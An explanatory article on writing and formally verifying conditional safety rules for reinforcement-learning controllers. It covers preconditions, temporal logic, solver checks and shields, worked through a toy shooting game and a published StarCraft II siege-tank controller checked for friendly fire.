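# Conditional safety rules for reinforcement-learning controllers, such as "fire only when aligned"

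## How a safety rule for a learned controller is written

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training shifts its choices towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have trained controllers this way for computer games, robots, cars and ships. A conditional safety rule allows an action only in certain situations. For example, the controller may fire only if it is aligned with the target, or accelerate only if it can still stop. Because such a rule is a logical implication, software can check a trained controller against it, sometimes for every situation in a given range at once. Other software can enforce the rule while the controller runs.

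### A small controller and its average reward

*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) explains the subject with a small maze game called MiniPacman. The state is what the controller observes, here the location and direction of Pacman, the ghost and the food. The actions are up, down, left, right and continue. The reward is 100 points for collecting the food and −1 for every other step. The policy is the learned function from states to actions. In most modern systems it is a neural network that scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

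This reward has no term for the ghost. Suppose that touching the ghost ends the game. A cautious policy takes the long way round, avoids the ghost every time, and finishes in 20 steps with 81 points. A bolder policy takes a short cut past the ghost. It usually finishes in 10 steps with 91 points, but in one game out of a hundred it walks into the ghost on the fifth step and ends with −5. It averages about 90 points, so training favors it over the cautious policy.

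For any fixed penalty for touching the ghost, some rate of collision is low enough to be worth the risk. With a penalty of 500 points, the bold policy still averages 85. With 1,000 points, it drops to 80 and the cautious policy scores higher, but a policy that hits the ghost once in a thousand games would average almost 90 under the same penalty. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalising unsafe actions during training does not guarantee that the controller will never choose one, even after exploration has ended and it takes the best action it knows. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) note in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning, despite its successes, can still fail catastrophically on occasion.

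Another common remedy assigns a separate cost to bad events and caps the expected total cost. Goodall and colleagues object that such a cap limits only the average across runs, so individual runs can still exceed it. If later costs are also discounted, as is usual, a policy can meet the cap by delaying the violation.

### Preconditions, prohibitions and obligations

An action rule constrains each decision directly. It is an implication between the action that the policy selects and the state in which it selects it. The implication P → Q reads "if P, then Q", and it is false in exactly one case, when P is true and Q is false. The part of the rule that speaks about the state is the state condition. Action rules come in three forms:

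- A precondition gives what must be true of the state before the policy may select an action: fire → aligned.
- A prohibition rules out an action in certain states: obstacle ahead → not forward.
- An obligation demands an action in certain states: must give way → turn.

The precondition "fire only when aligned" permits the controller to fire when aligned but does not require it to, though people often misread it as a requirement. Of the four possible combinations in the truth table, the rule forbids only firing while not aligned.

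| Aligned? | Fires? | fire → aligned | not aligned → not fire | aligned → fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | true |
| yes | no | true | true | **false** |
| no | yes | **false** | **false** | true |
| no | no | true | true | true |

The columns for "fire → aligned" and "not aligned → not fire" agree in every row because swapping the two sides of an implication and negating both never changes its truth. Logicians call this contraposition. A precondition and a prohibition are therefore the same kind of rule in different words. For example, "obstacle ahead → not forward" is equivalent to "forward → no obstacle ahead". The last column, "aligned → fire", is a different rule. A controller violates it by holding its fire while aligned, but not by shooting in a random direction. An engineer who reverses the arrow therefore permits the shots the rule was meant to prevent.

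An obligation restricts the controller much more than a prohibition does. Of MiniPacman's five actions, a prohibition removes one and an obligation removes four. Obligations can also conflict with other rules. If one rule requires a ship to turn to give way and another forbids turning because of shallow water, no action satisfies both. Preconditions alone cannot cause such a deadlock as long as some harmless action, such as waiting, has no precondition.

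A policy that never fires also satisfies the rule. It occupies only the two rows of the table with "no" under "Fires?", and "fire → aligned" is true in both. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which the implication is true because its "if" part never occurs. The policy passes even a rigorous check of the rule but is useless as a gunner. A separate check should test for the missing behaviour, for instance whether the policy fires in any state. An obligation can also hold vacuously, but its "if" part describes the state, so the controller cannot make it hold vacuously just by declining to act. It would have to avoid the situations in which it must give way.

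### From one decision to a whole run

The table covers a single moment. A run is a sequence of moments, and engineers write requirements on runs in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The most important operator is "always", written □ or G. The formula □(fire → aligned) is true of a run if the implication in the brackets is true at every step. Because "fire" is an action and "aligned" describes a state, the record of a run has to include both actions and states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines runs this way, as sequences that pair each input to the controller with its output.

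Brackets can change the meaning of a temporal-logic rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that patrols an office building and must stay out of the conference room while people are using it. The paper writes this rule as □busy ⇒ not in the room. Under the usual convention, □ applies only to what directly follows it, so the formula means that if the room is busy for ever, the robot is not in it at the start. The rule the paper describes in words is □(busy ⇒ not in the room).

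The conference-room rule also differs from the firing rule in that it relates two facts about the state and includes no action. An invariant is a condition on states that must hold at every moment of every run. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. For MiniPacman, the invariant is □(not ghost), where "ghost" is true whenever Pacman and the ghost share a cell.

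Checking the action rule "ghost in the next cell to the left → not left" requires only the current state and the selected action, while checking that invariant requires knowing how the ghost moves. A policy could obey the action rule and its counterparts for the other directions in every state and still lead the agent into a dead end, where the ghost catches it a few steps later in the kind of collision the rules were meant to prevent. An invariant concerns only reachable states, those that can occur when the policy runs in its environment from a permitted start. An action rule checked without a model of the environment covers unreachable states as well.

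Some requirements need memory. Checking "Whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds", another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, requires knowing when the valve opened as well as its current position. Goodall and colleagues treat a simpler case, □(a → Xb), where X means "at the next step". Whenever a occurs, b must occur one step later. They translate the formula into a monitor, a small machine that reads the run step by step and moves to a failure state on a violation. If a never occurs, the monitor stays in its starting state and reports no violation, so the rule is again satisfied vacuously, this time over a whole run.

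All the requirements so far are safety requirements, which state that something bad never happens. More exactly, every run that violates a safety requirement does so after some finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Once Pacman has touched the ghost, for example, □(not ghost) stays false. A liveness requirement states that something good eventually happens, such as Pacman reaching the food. No finite run can violate it, because the good event might still happen at the next step. The full task that Goodall and colleagues set for MiniPacman combines the safety requirement □(not ghost) with the liveness requirement ◇(food), where ◇ means "eventually". If Pacman finds a safe corner and stays there forever, it meets the safety requirement but violates the liveness requirement because it never eats.

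A rule that requires something good to happen can still be a safety requirement if it sets a deadline. Könighofer and colleagues, for example, count "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety requirement. If the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, the failure is clear and cannot be undone. A designer who fears that a controller will satisfy its safety rules by doing nothing can therefore add a rule that requires it to act by a deadline, and that rule will also be a safety requirement.

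### Checking a rule with a solver

A controller with continuous observations, such as distances and speeds, has too many states to try one by one. The usual way to check that a rule holds in all of them is to negate the rule and search for a state where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. This search uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist.

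A toy example shows both outcomes. Suppose a ship's controller observes only the distance d to another vessel, in kilometres, and can either turn or keep course. The policy scores turning at 2 − d and keeping course at d − 3, and selects the higher score. The rule is an obligation to turn whenever d is at most 3. Its negation is that keeping course scores higher at some distance between 0 and 3, which requires d − 3 > 2 − d, or d > 2.5. The solver can return d = 2.75, where turning scores −0.75 and keeping course scores −0.25. This is a counterexample, a state in which the policy selects an action that the rule forbids. A weaker rule requires the ship to turn only within 2 kilometres. The constraints are then d ≤ 2 and d > 2.5, which no number satisfies, and this proves that the policy turns at every distance from 0 to 2 kilometres.

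Real policies are harder to verify because neural networks are nonlinear. A typical unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one, so each unit splits the problem into two cases, and the cases multiply. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the problem is NP-hard and that the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) includes "unknown" among the answers that some methods return, which means the method has neither proved nor disproved the property. Falsification, which searches for counterexamples by testing, is good at finding bugs, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds none does not guarantee correctness.

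Papers usually describe a check by a network, a set of inputs and a set of outputs, but the notation is easy to misread because they differ on what the output set contains. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* it contains the permitted outputs, so a counterexample is an input whose output falls outside it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) also uses it for the condition the network should satisfy. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) it contains the undesired outputs, so a counterexample is an input whose output falls inside it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) uses both conventions. It introduces the output condition as the results to guarantee, then sets it to the negation of the desired property in its worked example.

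Marzari and colleagues define the output set as the unsafe actions, but the condition in their first example describes the safe ones. In that example, a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. It scores the actions forward, left and right as y₀, y₁ and y₂. The printed condition is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which means that left or right scores higher than forward. A reader who gave a solver this condition as the unsafe one would get a "counterexample" in which the robot obeys the rule. Readers should therefore work out by hand which outputs count as a violation before trusting any verdict.

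### Step-wise and multi-step verification

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues sort methods for checking trained policies by whether they are formal or probabilistic, how far ahead in time they check, and how strong a guarantee they give. Time matters most for action rules. Step-wise verification checks whether the policy selects an unsafe action in a given state or range of states, but not what happens next. The toy ship's check was step-wise. This kind of check needs no model of the environment, so it can be done with general-purpose tools for neural networks, which the survey describes as the most mature in the field. Only three entries in the survey's comparison table cover more than one step.

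Multi-step verification checks whether the policy, running in its environment from a permitted start, can ever reach an unsafe state. Verifying an invariant requires this check, which needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. According to the survey, a policy that is locally robust at every step may still cause an accident as small errors build up over a long run. But multi-step verification is harder to do, because the number of states to consider grows quickly with the length of the run and approximations get looser. Multi-step methods also still lack standard benchmarks.

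Stronger guarantees also take longer to compute. Some newer methods look for all the states in which a policy breaks its rule, whereas an ordinary check stops at the first. The survey reports that on VCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method mapped the whole unsafe region in 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method covered 90.5 per cent of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. The faster result may be enough for deciding where to retrain a policy, but it does not prove that the rest of the state space is safe.

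### Shields

Verification checks a policy without changing it, whereas a shield replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones while the controller runs. In a simple example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an obstacle is on the left, the policy outputs "turn left", and the shield substitutes "turn right". Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety in reactive systems. They require a shield to interfere as little as possible, so it must let every safe action through. In a variant that Könighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses, so no replacement is necessary.

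To enforce a plain action rule, a shield only has to evaluate the state condition and block the actions the rule forbids. To protect an invariant, it has to look ahead using a model of the environment, so its guarantee holds only relative to that model. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield cannot prevent harm that arises from something the model leaves out. They also note that no shield exists for a state without any safe action, as with the ship that must turn but is not allowed to; the practical solution is to relax the requirements. A shield also does not prevent vacuous satisfaction, because if a policy never fires, a shield for "fire → aligned" never has an action to replace.

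## A shooting game: fire only when aligned

In an arcade shooter such as *Space Invaders*, a ship moves left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires straight up at targets. The rule "fire only when aligned" suits such a game well, but a literature search found no published shooter controller that had been checked against it. Researchers have usually judged these controllers by their results or by where they shoot. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues examined a Space Invaders controller with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. Half-trained versions seemed to spray shots without aim, while the fully trained version tracked single aliens before firing. *Learning to Shoot in First Person Shooter Games* (2018) reports how often a bot shot in each direction. After 1,500 lives, the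 bot clearly preferred the directions where opponents were most likely to be. Jiang and Stoll gave a controller for the game Asteroids a separate aiming module and measured how long the ship survived. These studies provide evidence about typical play, but they do not rule out a stray shot in a situation that did not come up.

The alignment example in this section is invented for illustration. The nearest published rule comes from the game Assault, where a player who fires too often in a short time overheats the weapon and loses a life, so the controller should not fire when the heat bar is almost full. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) considered this an easy requirement in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, yet every trained controller they tested let the weapon overheat.

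### The game and the rule

The screen has seven columns, numbered 1 to 7. The ship is in column x and a single target is in column y. The rule is

□(fire → |x − y| ≤ ε)

where the tolerance ε is the largest sideways distance at which the ship still counts as aligned. There are 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of positions. With ε = 0, the rule permits firing in the 7 pairs where x and y are equal. With ε = 1, it also permits firing from a neighbouring column, which adds 12 pairs and makes 19.

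The word "fire" in the rule has to cover every action that releases a shot. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) lists six actions for Space Invaders: do nothing, move right, move left, fire, move right and fire, and move left and fire. The last three release a shot. If the rule covered only the plain "fire" action, a policy that always moved and fired at the same time would satisfy it while shooting at random. Training would not necessarily correct this, because the rewards in the paper include no deduction for a missed shot. An alien is worth 5 to 30 points, depending on its row, and an extra ship that appears occasionally is worth 200.

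### Checking a small policy by hand

Now suppose that the ship and the target can be anywhere between 1 and 7, including between columns. The policy observes only the offset d = x − y, which lies between −6 and 6, and chooses between firing and waiting. It scores firing at 1 − |d| and waiting at 0.2, and takes the action with the higher score, so it fires when |d| < 0.8.

This policy is a neural network with two units of the kind described earlier, which output zero for a negative input. One unit receives d and the other receives −d. If d is 0.7, they output 0.7 and 0; if d is −0.7, they output 0 and 0.7. Their outputs always sum to |d|, and the network subtracts this sum from 1 to get the score for firing.

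To check the rule with ε = 0.5, a solver looks for an offset where the policy fires although |d| is above 0.5. It can check the two units one at a time. When d is positive, the constraints are 1 − d > 0.2 and d > 0.5, which every number between 0.5 and 0.8 satisfies. At d = 0.7, for instance, firing scores 0.3 and waiting scores 0.2, so the policy fires when it should not. By symmetry, the same happens when d is negative. With ε = 0.8, the constraints for positive d become d < 0.8 and d > 0.8, which no number satisfies, and by symmetry no negative offset breaks the rule either. The rule therefore holds at every offset. The check covers every offset a run can produce, so the rule also holds at every moment of every run, as the □ requires.

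The counterexample at offset 0.7 shows that the policy breaks the rule in some state, but the game may never reach that state. In the original game, the ship and the target occupy whole columns, so every offset is a whole number. There, the same policy fires only at d = 0 and satisfies the rule even with ε = 0.

Checks of real networks take the same form with more inputs. *Reluplex* (2017) checks networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid an intruder. One property requires the advice "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The paper writes this property as a range for each of five inputs, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, plus a comparison of the scores. In these networks the lowest score wins, so the property requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. The comparison must therefore be the reverse of the one in the shooting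 game, where the highest score wins.

### Choosing the tolerance

The small policy fails at one tolerance and passes at another, so it matters how ε is chosen. If the target is one column wide and shots are very thin, a shot hits when |d| is at most 0.5, so the right tolerance is 0.5. The proof for ε = 0.8 is valid, but the rule with that tolerance permits shots at offsets between 0.5 and 0.8, all of which miss. An engineer who loosened ε until the check succeeded would be fitting the rule to the policy.

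Changing the policy is better. The policy fires when |d| is below 1 − w, where w is the score for waiting, so the rule holds whenever w is at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.5, raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 is enough.

A tolerance can also be too small. ε = 0 is reasonable when positions are whole columns, but when they are continuous, the ship may never be at an offset of exactly 0, the only one at which it could fire. For example, a ship moving past a stationary target in steps of 0.4 columns can go from an offset of −0.1 to 0.3 without being at 0. To guarantee that at least one step lands between −ε and ε, that interval must be at least as long as a step, so 2ε ≥ 0.4, or ε ≥ 0.2. The useful tolerances in this game run from 0.2 to 0.5.

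### A policy that never fires

Firing never scores above 1, so if the score for waiting is raised to 1 or more, the ship never fires and the policy passes for every tolerance. This is the vacuous satisfaction described earlier, and training can produce something close to it. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a set of safety tasks built in the shooter Doom. In one of them, Collateral Damage, a stationary controller with a rocket launcher has to hit fast-moving hostile units without harming neutral ones nearby. In the benchmark's strict setting, where a violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty, a controller trained with no regard for harm hit 10.12 targets per episode on average, while one trained to keep harm within a limit hit 0.15. These figures count hits and not shots, but Tomilin and colleagues interpret such near-zero rewards as overly cautious behaviour.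 The penalty for a mistake was so high that exploring was not worthwhile.

The easiest fix is to check separately, as mentioned earlier, that the policy fires in some state. A solver that looks for an offset where firing scores above 0.2 can return d = 0. This check needs no new state variable, but it proves only that the policy fires in one state, which may be unreachable.

A stronger option is to keep fire → |d| ≤ 0.5 and add an obligation to fire, |d| ≤ 0.3 → fire. The policy with a waiting score of 0.5 satisfies both rules, and between 0.3 and 0.5 they leave the choice to training. If both rules used the same tolerance, they would settle every decision and leave nothing to learn. The obligation doesn't need a new state variable either. Its drawback is that the ship has to fire whenever the target is close to straight ahead, whatever else is in the way. Any exception added to the firing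 rule must also be added to the obligation, or the two will conflict.

The engineer can also require a result, as the MiniPacman task does by adding ◇(food) to its safety requirement. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) does the same for a controller that has to reach a goal in a grid with bombs. In the shooting game, with ∧ for "and", the requirement becomes

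□(fire → |x − y| ≤ ε) ∧ ◇(hit)

◇(fire) is weaker than ◇(hit), because a single shot would satisfy it even if it missed. But "hit" is a new state variable, and a step-wise check cannot establish that a hit will eventually happen, because that depends on how the ship and the target move. The engineer needs a model of the game and has to assume that the ship can line up with the target.

### A target that moves

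So far, the target has stood still during the shot's flight. Suppose it moves one column to the right at every step and a shot takes three steps to reach it. If the ship fires when x = y = 2, it obeys the rule with ε = 0 but misses, because the target is in column 5 by the time the shot arrives in column 2. If the ship fires from x = 5 while the target is at y = 2, it breaks the rule but hits the target.

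The same thing happens everywhere on the screen. Suppose that the target turns round when it reaches column 7, as the aliens in such games do at the edge. For a target that is moving right when the ship fires, or is about to turn at column 7, the positions are:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's column when the ship fires | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Target's column when the shot arrives | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

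The two numbers differ in every column, so the rule permits seven shots that all miss and forbids the seven that would hit. Widening the tolerance does not help much. To permit all seven hits, ε would have to be 3, and the rule would then permit firing in 37 of the 49 pairs, with 30 of those shots missing.

The repair is to compare the ship's column with the place where the target will be:

□(fire → |x − (y + 3v)| ≤ ε)

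Here v is the target's speed in columns per step, positive to the right and negative to the left. It is an extra state variable that a single screen image does not show. The Space Invaders controller in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* receives four consecutive frames together, from which a network can compute movement.

The number 3 is an assumption about the flight time. If targets appear at different distances, the flight time varies and distance becomes another state variable. In Collateral Damage, for example, the units are 256 to 456 game units away on the easiest level and 544 to 744 on the hardest, where the targets also move twice as fast.

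The repaired rule also assumes that the target keeps moving in the same direction. For a target in column 5 moving right, it predicts column 8, which does not exist. With ε = 0, the rule therefore forbids every shot at a right-moving target in columns 5, 6 and 7, although shots from columns 6, 5 and 4, respectively, would hit. Including the turn at the edge in the rule would fix this but make it more complicated. If the target could turn at any step, no firing position would guarantee a hit.

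By now, the state condition is close to a prediction of whether the shot will hit. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) proves the outcome itself, instead of relying on a state condition, in a simplified version of Pong, where a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The proof combines equations for the ball's motion with the controller and shows that the paddle is always in place when the ball reaches the bottom. A comparable proof for the shooting game would show that every shot hits. It would depend on the same assumptions about the target, written as equations of motion instead of a term in the rule.

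### Bystanders in the line of fire

The alignment rule doesn't require a clear line of fire, so it permits an aligned shot that destroys a friendly unit between the ship and the target. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Space Invaders network attended to the area directly above the ship, and suggested that this may help it determine whether it has a clear shot.

Explosive weapons make the problem worse because they can harm a friendly unit that is outside the line of fire. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of a rocket that hits its target directly but harms a neutral unit beside it. On the easiest level of the ordinary version of Collateral Damage, the controller trained without regard for harm eliminated 78.61 targets and 41.06 neutral units per episode, about one neutral unit for every two targets. The best of the methods that limit harm reduced the neutral units to 5.03,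 but also reduced the targets to 43.27. Another method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each neutral unit eliminated. Doubling that penalty cut the neutral units from 24.60 to 8.55 and the targets from 64.79 to 30.41. These methods trade harm against hits on average, so some harm remains.

An action rule can instead exclude the dangerous shots one by one. If the friendly unit is in column z, the repaired rule is

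□(fire → (|x − y| ≤ ε ∧ |x − z| > r))

where r is how many columns the explosion reaches to either side. For a simple bullet, r is 0. Published work has applied formal verification to rules that protect a controller's own side, as *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) does for a tank in StarCraft II.

The repaired rule reduces the number of aligned arrangements in which the ship may fire. With whole columns, a stationary target and ε = 0, the ship is aligned in 49 arrangements, one for each combination of the column shared by the ship and target and the position of the friendly unit. The repaired rule permits firing in 42 of them if r = 0, and in 30 if the explosion reaches one column to each side. If the friendly unit can also move one column per step in either direction during the three steps of flight, the ship has to keep four columns clear on each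 side and may fire in only 6.

Each additional friendly unit adds a position to the state and a condition to the rule, and Collateral Damage has four to six neutral units. The rule for a bullet also forbids some harmless shots, because it applies whether a friendly unit is behind the target or in front of it. Permitting these shots requires knowing each unit's row as well as its column, and assuming that the bullet stops at the target.

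### Wrong readings

All the rules above assume that the controller knows positions exactly. Suppose the sensor reports an offset m that can differ from the true offset d by up to 0.2. The policy with a waiting score of 0.5 fires when |m| is below 0.5. If the true offset is 0.6 and the sensor reports 0.4, the policy fires and misses. A check of fire → |m| ≤ 0.5 still succeeds because it tests the reported offset, which is within the limit.

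One repair is to leave a margin. If the error is never larger than δ, the true offset is at most |m| + δ, so the rule

□(fire → |m| ≤ ε − δ)

guarantees that |d| is at most ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the ship may fire only when the reading is within 0.3, which the policy achieves with a waiting score of 0.7. It then gives up some shots at readings between 0.3 and 0.5 that would have hit.

Alternatively, the engineer can keep the rule about the true offset and give the solver the error as another unknown between −0.2 and 0.2. With a waiting score of 0.5, the solver can find the combination above, a true offset of 0.6 and an error of −0.2. With a waiting score of 0.7, it proves that no such combination exists. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, step-wise checks typically cover sensor noise similarly, by testing a whole neighbourhood of inputs around a given state.

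Both versions assume that δ is the largest possible error. When nobody can guarantee this, the margin may have to come from data. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, took this approach with a simulated F-16 that had to stay within a band of permitted airspeeds. Their shield filters the controller's actions using conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from the errors in earlier predictions. They report that the aircraft met its requirement with little loss of performance. In the shooting game, a margin that covered 95 per cent of errors would still allow some shots at targets that only seem aligned, so the guarantee would no longer be absolute.

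Controllers that play from screen images have to infer positions. In another HASARD task, a descent into a cave, adding exact distance information to the image raised the reward by 34 per cent, which suggests that the controller judged distances poorly without it. The program that checks the rule can also misread the screen. For some of their Atari properties, Giacobbe and Kroening had to locate objects by their pixels, which they describe as the most error-prone kind of labelling. Such an error can make the program count a misaligned shot as aligned, even when the controller has seen the target correctly.

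A moving target requires a larger margin because any error in its estimated speed grows during the shot's flight. An error of 0.1 columns per step becomes 0.3 columns over three steps. Adding an error of 0.2 columns in the position brings the margin to 0.5. This leaves no tolerance, so the ship may fire only when the predicted offset is exactly zero, which would almost never happen in practice. Rewording the rule can't recover those shots safely, but a better sensor or a faster shot could. With a flight time of one step, the margin falls to 0.3, which leaves a tolerance of 0.2.

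## StarCraft II: a tank that must hold fire near its own side

In the strategy game StarCraft II, a siege tank's shells also damage units around the target, including friendly ones. According to a player's post in the official forum thread *Terran Bio and Siege Tank Friendly Fire Question*, units close to the impact take full damage, those a little further out take half, and those at the edge take a quarter. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Nicholas Ernest, Timothy Arnett and Zachariah Phillips trained a controller for such a tank and the units around it, then used a solver to check when the tank fires.

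In the training battle, six marines, the tank and a medivac (an aircraft that heals marines) fight 16 zerglings, fast alien creatures that attack only at close range. The tank stays in "siege mode", so it cannot move and cannot hit units very close to it. When the game's built-in controllers command both sides, the marines' side loses, and at least seven zerglings survive on average.

### A controller made of fuzzy rules

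The policy in this study is a set of fuzzy rules rather than a neural network. These are if-then statements about labels such as "very low health", and unlike in ordinary logic, a value can fit a label partly. For example, a target with 10 per cent of its health left might fit "very low" to degree 0.6 and "low" to degree 0.4. If one fuzzy rule gives a bid of 1 for attacking a target with very low health, and another gives 0.75 for low health, a simple fuzzy controller would take the weighted average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Training can adjust both the fuzzy rules and the curves that define how well each value fits each label.

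Ernest and colleagues scale the inputs and bids to between 0 and 1. At each step, the controller calculates a bid for every enemy a marine could attack, and the marine attacks the one with the highest bid. The medivac chooses which unit to heal in the same way. The tank also chooses the target with the highest bid, but fires only if that bid is above 0.5.

Three groups of fuzzy rules produce the tank's bid. The first rates how effective a shot would be, using the splash damage to the enemy and the target's health. The second rates how safe the shot would be, using the splash damage to friendly units and the health of the weakest friendly unit in range. The third combines the two ratings into the bid.

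This division keeps the controller small, with 75 fuzzy rules for the tank and 150 in total. Ernest and colleagues also trained a version with a single group of 625 rules for the tank. It finished training with a slightly higher score, but they kept the divided version because it is easier to verify and explain. A single group for all the units would have needed more than 39 million rules, too many for the computer's memory, and a reduced version with about 4.2 million performed much worse. The results suggest that dividing the rules to make verification easier lowers performance only slightly here, but training involves chance, and another run could have ranked the divided version above the 625-rule one.

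### Training by selection

A genetic algorithm trained the controller. It starts with a population of candidates, each a complete set of fuzzy rules and curves, and scores them in battle. It then creates the next generation by recombining and randomly changing earlier candidates, favoring those with higher scores. Ernest and colleagues used 60 candidates over 50 generations and tested each candidate in three battles per generation, for a total of 9,000 battles. Because a candidate's performance can vary between battles, they counted only the worst of its three scores.

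The score for a battle was

25 × marines alive + friendly health left − enemy health left − time steps/100

The paper's text gives 50 points per marine, but the formula and the breakdown of the best score both use 25. The best candidate killed all the zerglings and kept four marines alive, for a score of 100 + 292 − 0 − 2.51 = 389.49. Ernest and colleagues say its performance is likely superhuman, but note that this depends on the human player and that nothing limited the controller's speed. The controller issued more than 70 commands per second.

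The score has no separate term for friendly fire, so a marine's death lowers it by the same amount whether a zergling or the tank kills the marine. A shell that kills a marine with 5 health points left lowers the score by 25 + 5 = 30 points. If the same shell also removes more than 30 health points from the zerglings, it raises the score overall, other things being equal. Training can therefore favour a tank that shoots its own side, much as it favoured the bold policy in MiniPacman.

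Thales, a defence and technology company, sells the software used for both the fuzzy rules and the genetic algorithm. The product page, *AI toolkit for civil and military critical decisions*, lists air defence and fighter aircraft among the software's applications and offers three types of licence. All three authors declare in the paper that they work for Thales Avionics in Cincinnati. They cannot share the software or the trained controller openly, so outsiders cannot rerun their proofs on the same controller.

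Training a controller with the toolkit does not by itself produce such proofs. Steffen, Louw and colleagues (2025), in *A Genetic Fuzzy-Enabled Framework on Robotic Manipulation for In-Space Servicing*, used it to train a controller for a simulated robot arm. They tested the arm in about a million simulations with small random changes to its mass and length, and it reached its target every time. They left further verification to future work.

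### The four specifications

Ernest and colleagues call their safety rules "specifications", which helps distinguish them from the fuzzy rules inside the controller. They first wrote four specifications in words, then replaced labels such as "very low" with numbers taken from the controller's curves.

| Specification | Formula | Controller as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Healing: bid very low for a marine in very good health that is not under attack | □((marine health > 0.75 ∧ damage rate = 0) → healing bid < 0.25) | Fails, with a bid of 0.30 |
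| Marine firing: bid very low for a nearly dead target if another marine has already bid to attack it | □((target health < 0.15 ∧ marines assigned > 0) → firing bid < 0.25) | Holds |
| Tank firing: if the splash would hit a friendly unit in poor health, fire only to do very high damage to the enemy | □((friendly splash > 0 ∧ lowest friendly health > 0.15 ∧ lowest friendly health < 0.40 ∧ shot effectiveness < 0.75) → firing bid < 0.50) | Fails, with a bid of 0.55 |
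| No splash: never cause splash damage to a friendly unit | friendly splash > 0 → firing bid < 0.50 | Fails in the same state |

The paper prints the last formula without □, the "always" operator, but the word "never" in the specification requires it.

To check the specifications, the team translated the controller into JKind's input language. *The JKind Model Checker* (2017) describes JKind as an open-source tool developed by Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota that uses solvers to prove or disprove safety properties.

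The marine firing specification held without any correction, although training did not explicitly require it. Two marines that shoot at the same nearly dead zergling may waste a shot, and wasted shots tend to lower the score, so training may have favoured this behaviour.

The healing and marine firing specifications limit bids, which is weaker than limiting actions. The medivac heals the unit with the highest bid, so a healthy marine with a bid of 0.2 is still healed if a wounded marine's bid is 0.1. To prevent this, a specification would have to compare the two bids. The tank, however, holds its fire unless a bid exceeds 0.5. Keeping a bid below 0.5 prevents the shot, so the tank firing and no-splash specifications do limit actions.

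### Editing the controller and proving it again

The counterexample to the healing specification was a marine with full health and a damage rate of zero, for which the controller bid 0.30. Both inputs are at the end of their range, so only one fuzzy rule applies: if health is very high and there is no damage, the bid is low. Ernest and colleagues changed "low" to "very low". A correction this direct is rarely possible in a neural network, because many weights usually contribute to each output.

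Ernest and colleagues also staged a small battle with two wounded marines, a medivac and two zerglings. The original controller healed the less wounded marine first, and the other one died. After the correction, the medivac healed the more badly wounded marine first and both survived. The battle shows the benefit of the change but cannot prove that the controller always meets the specification. At a health of 0.8, for example, neighbouring fuzzy rules may also affect the bid, so correcting the rule for full health might not be enough. They therefore ran the formal check again after their corrections.

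In the tank's counterexample, the friendly splash was 0.35 and the weakest friendly unit in range had a health of 0.25. The controller rated both the effectiveness and the safety of the shot at 0.5 and produced a bid of 0.55, so the tank would fire. The designers lowered the outputs of the safety group step by step until JKind proved the specification. They noted that changing any of the three groups could probably have worked, but they wanted the labels to keep their meaning, so that a shell that hits a weak friendly unit would count as unsafe.

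A careless edit to the effectiveness group could also have passed the check. The tank firing specification applies only when the controller's own rating of the shot is below 0.75. If an edit made that group rate every shot at 0.75 or more, the specification would hold vacuously, and the tank could fire at any target, whatever the danger to its own side. An engineer can prevent this by writing the state condition in terms of the enemy splash damage and the target's health. Those values come from the game, so an edit to the controller cannot change them.

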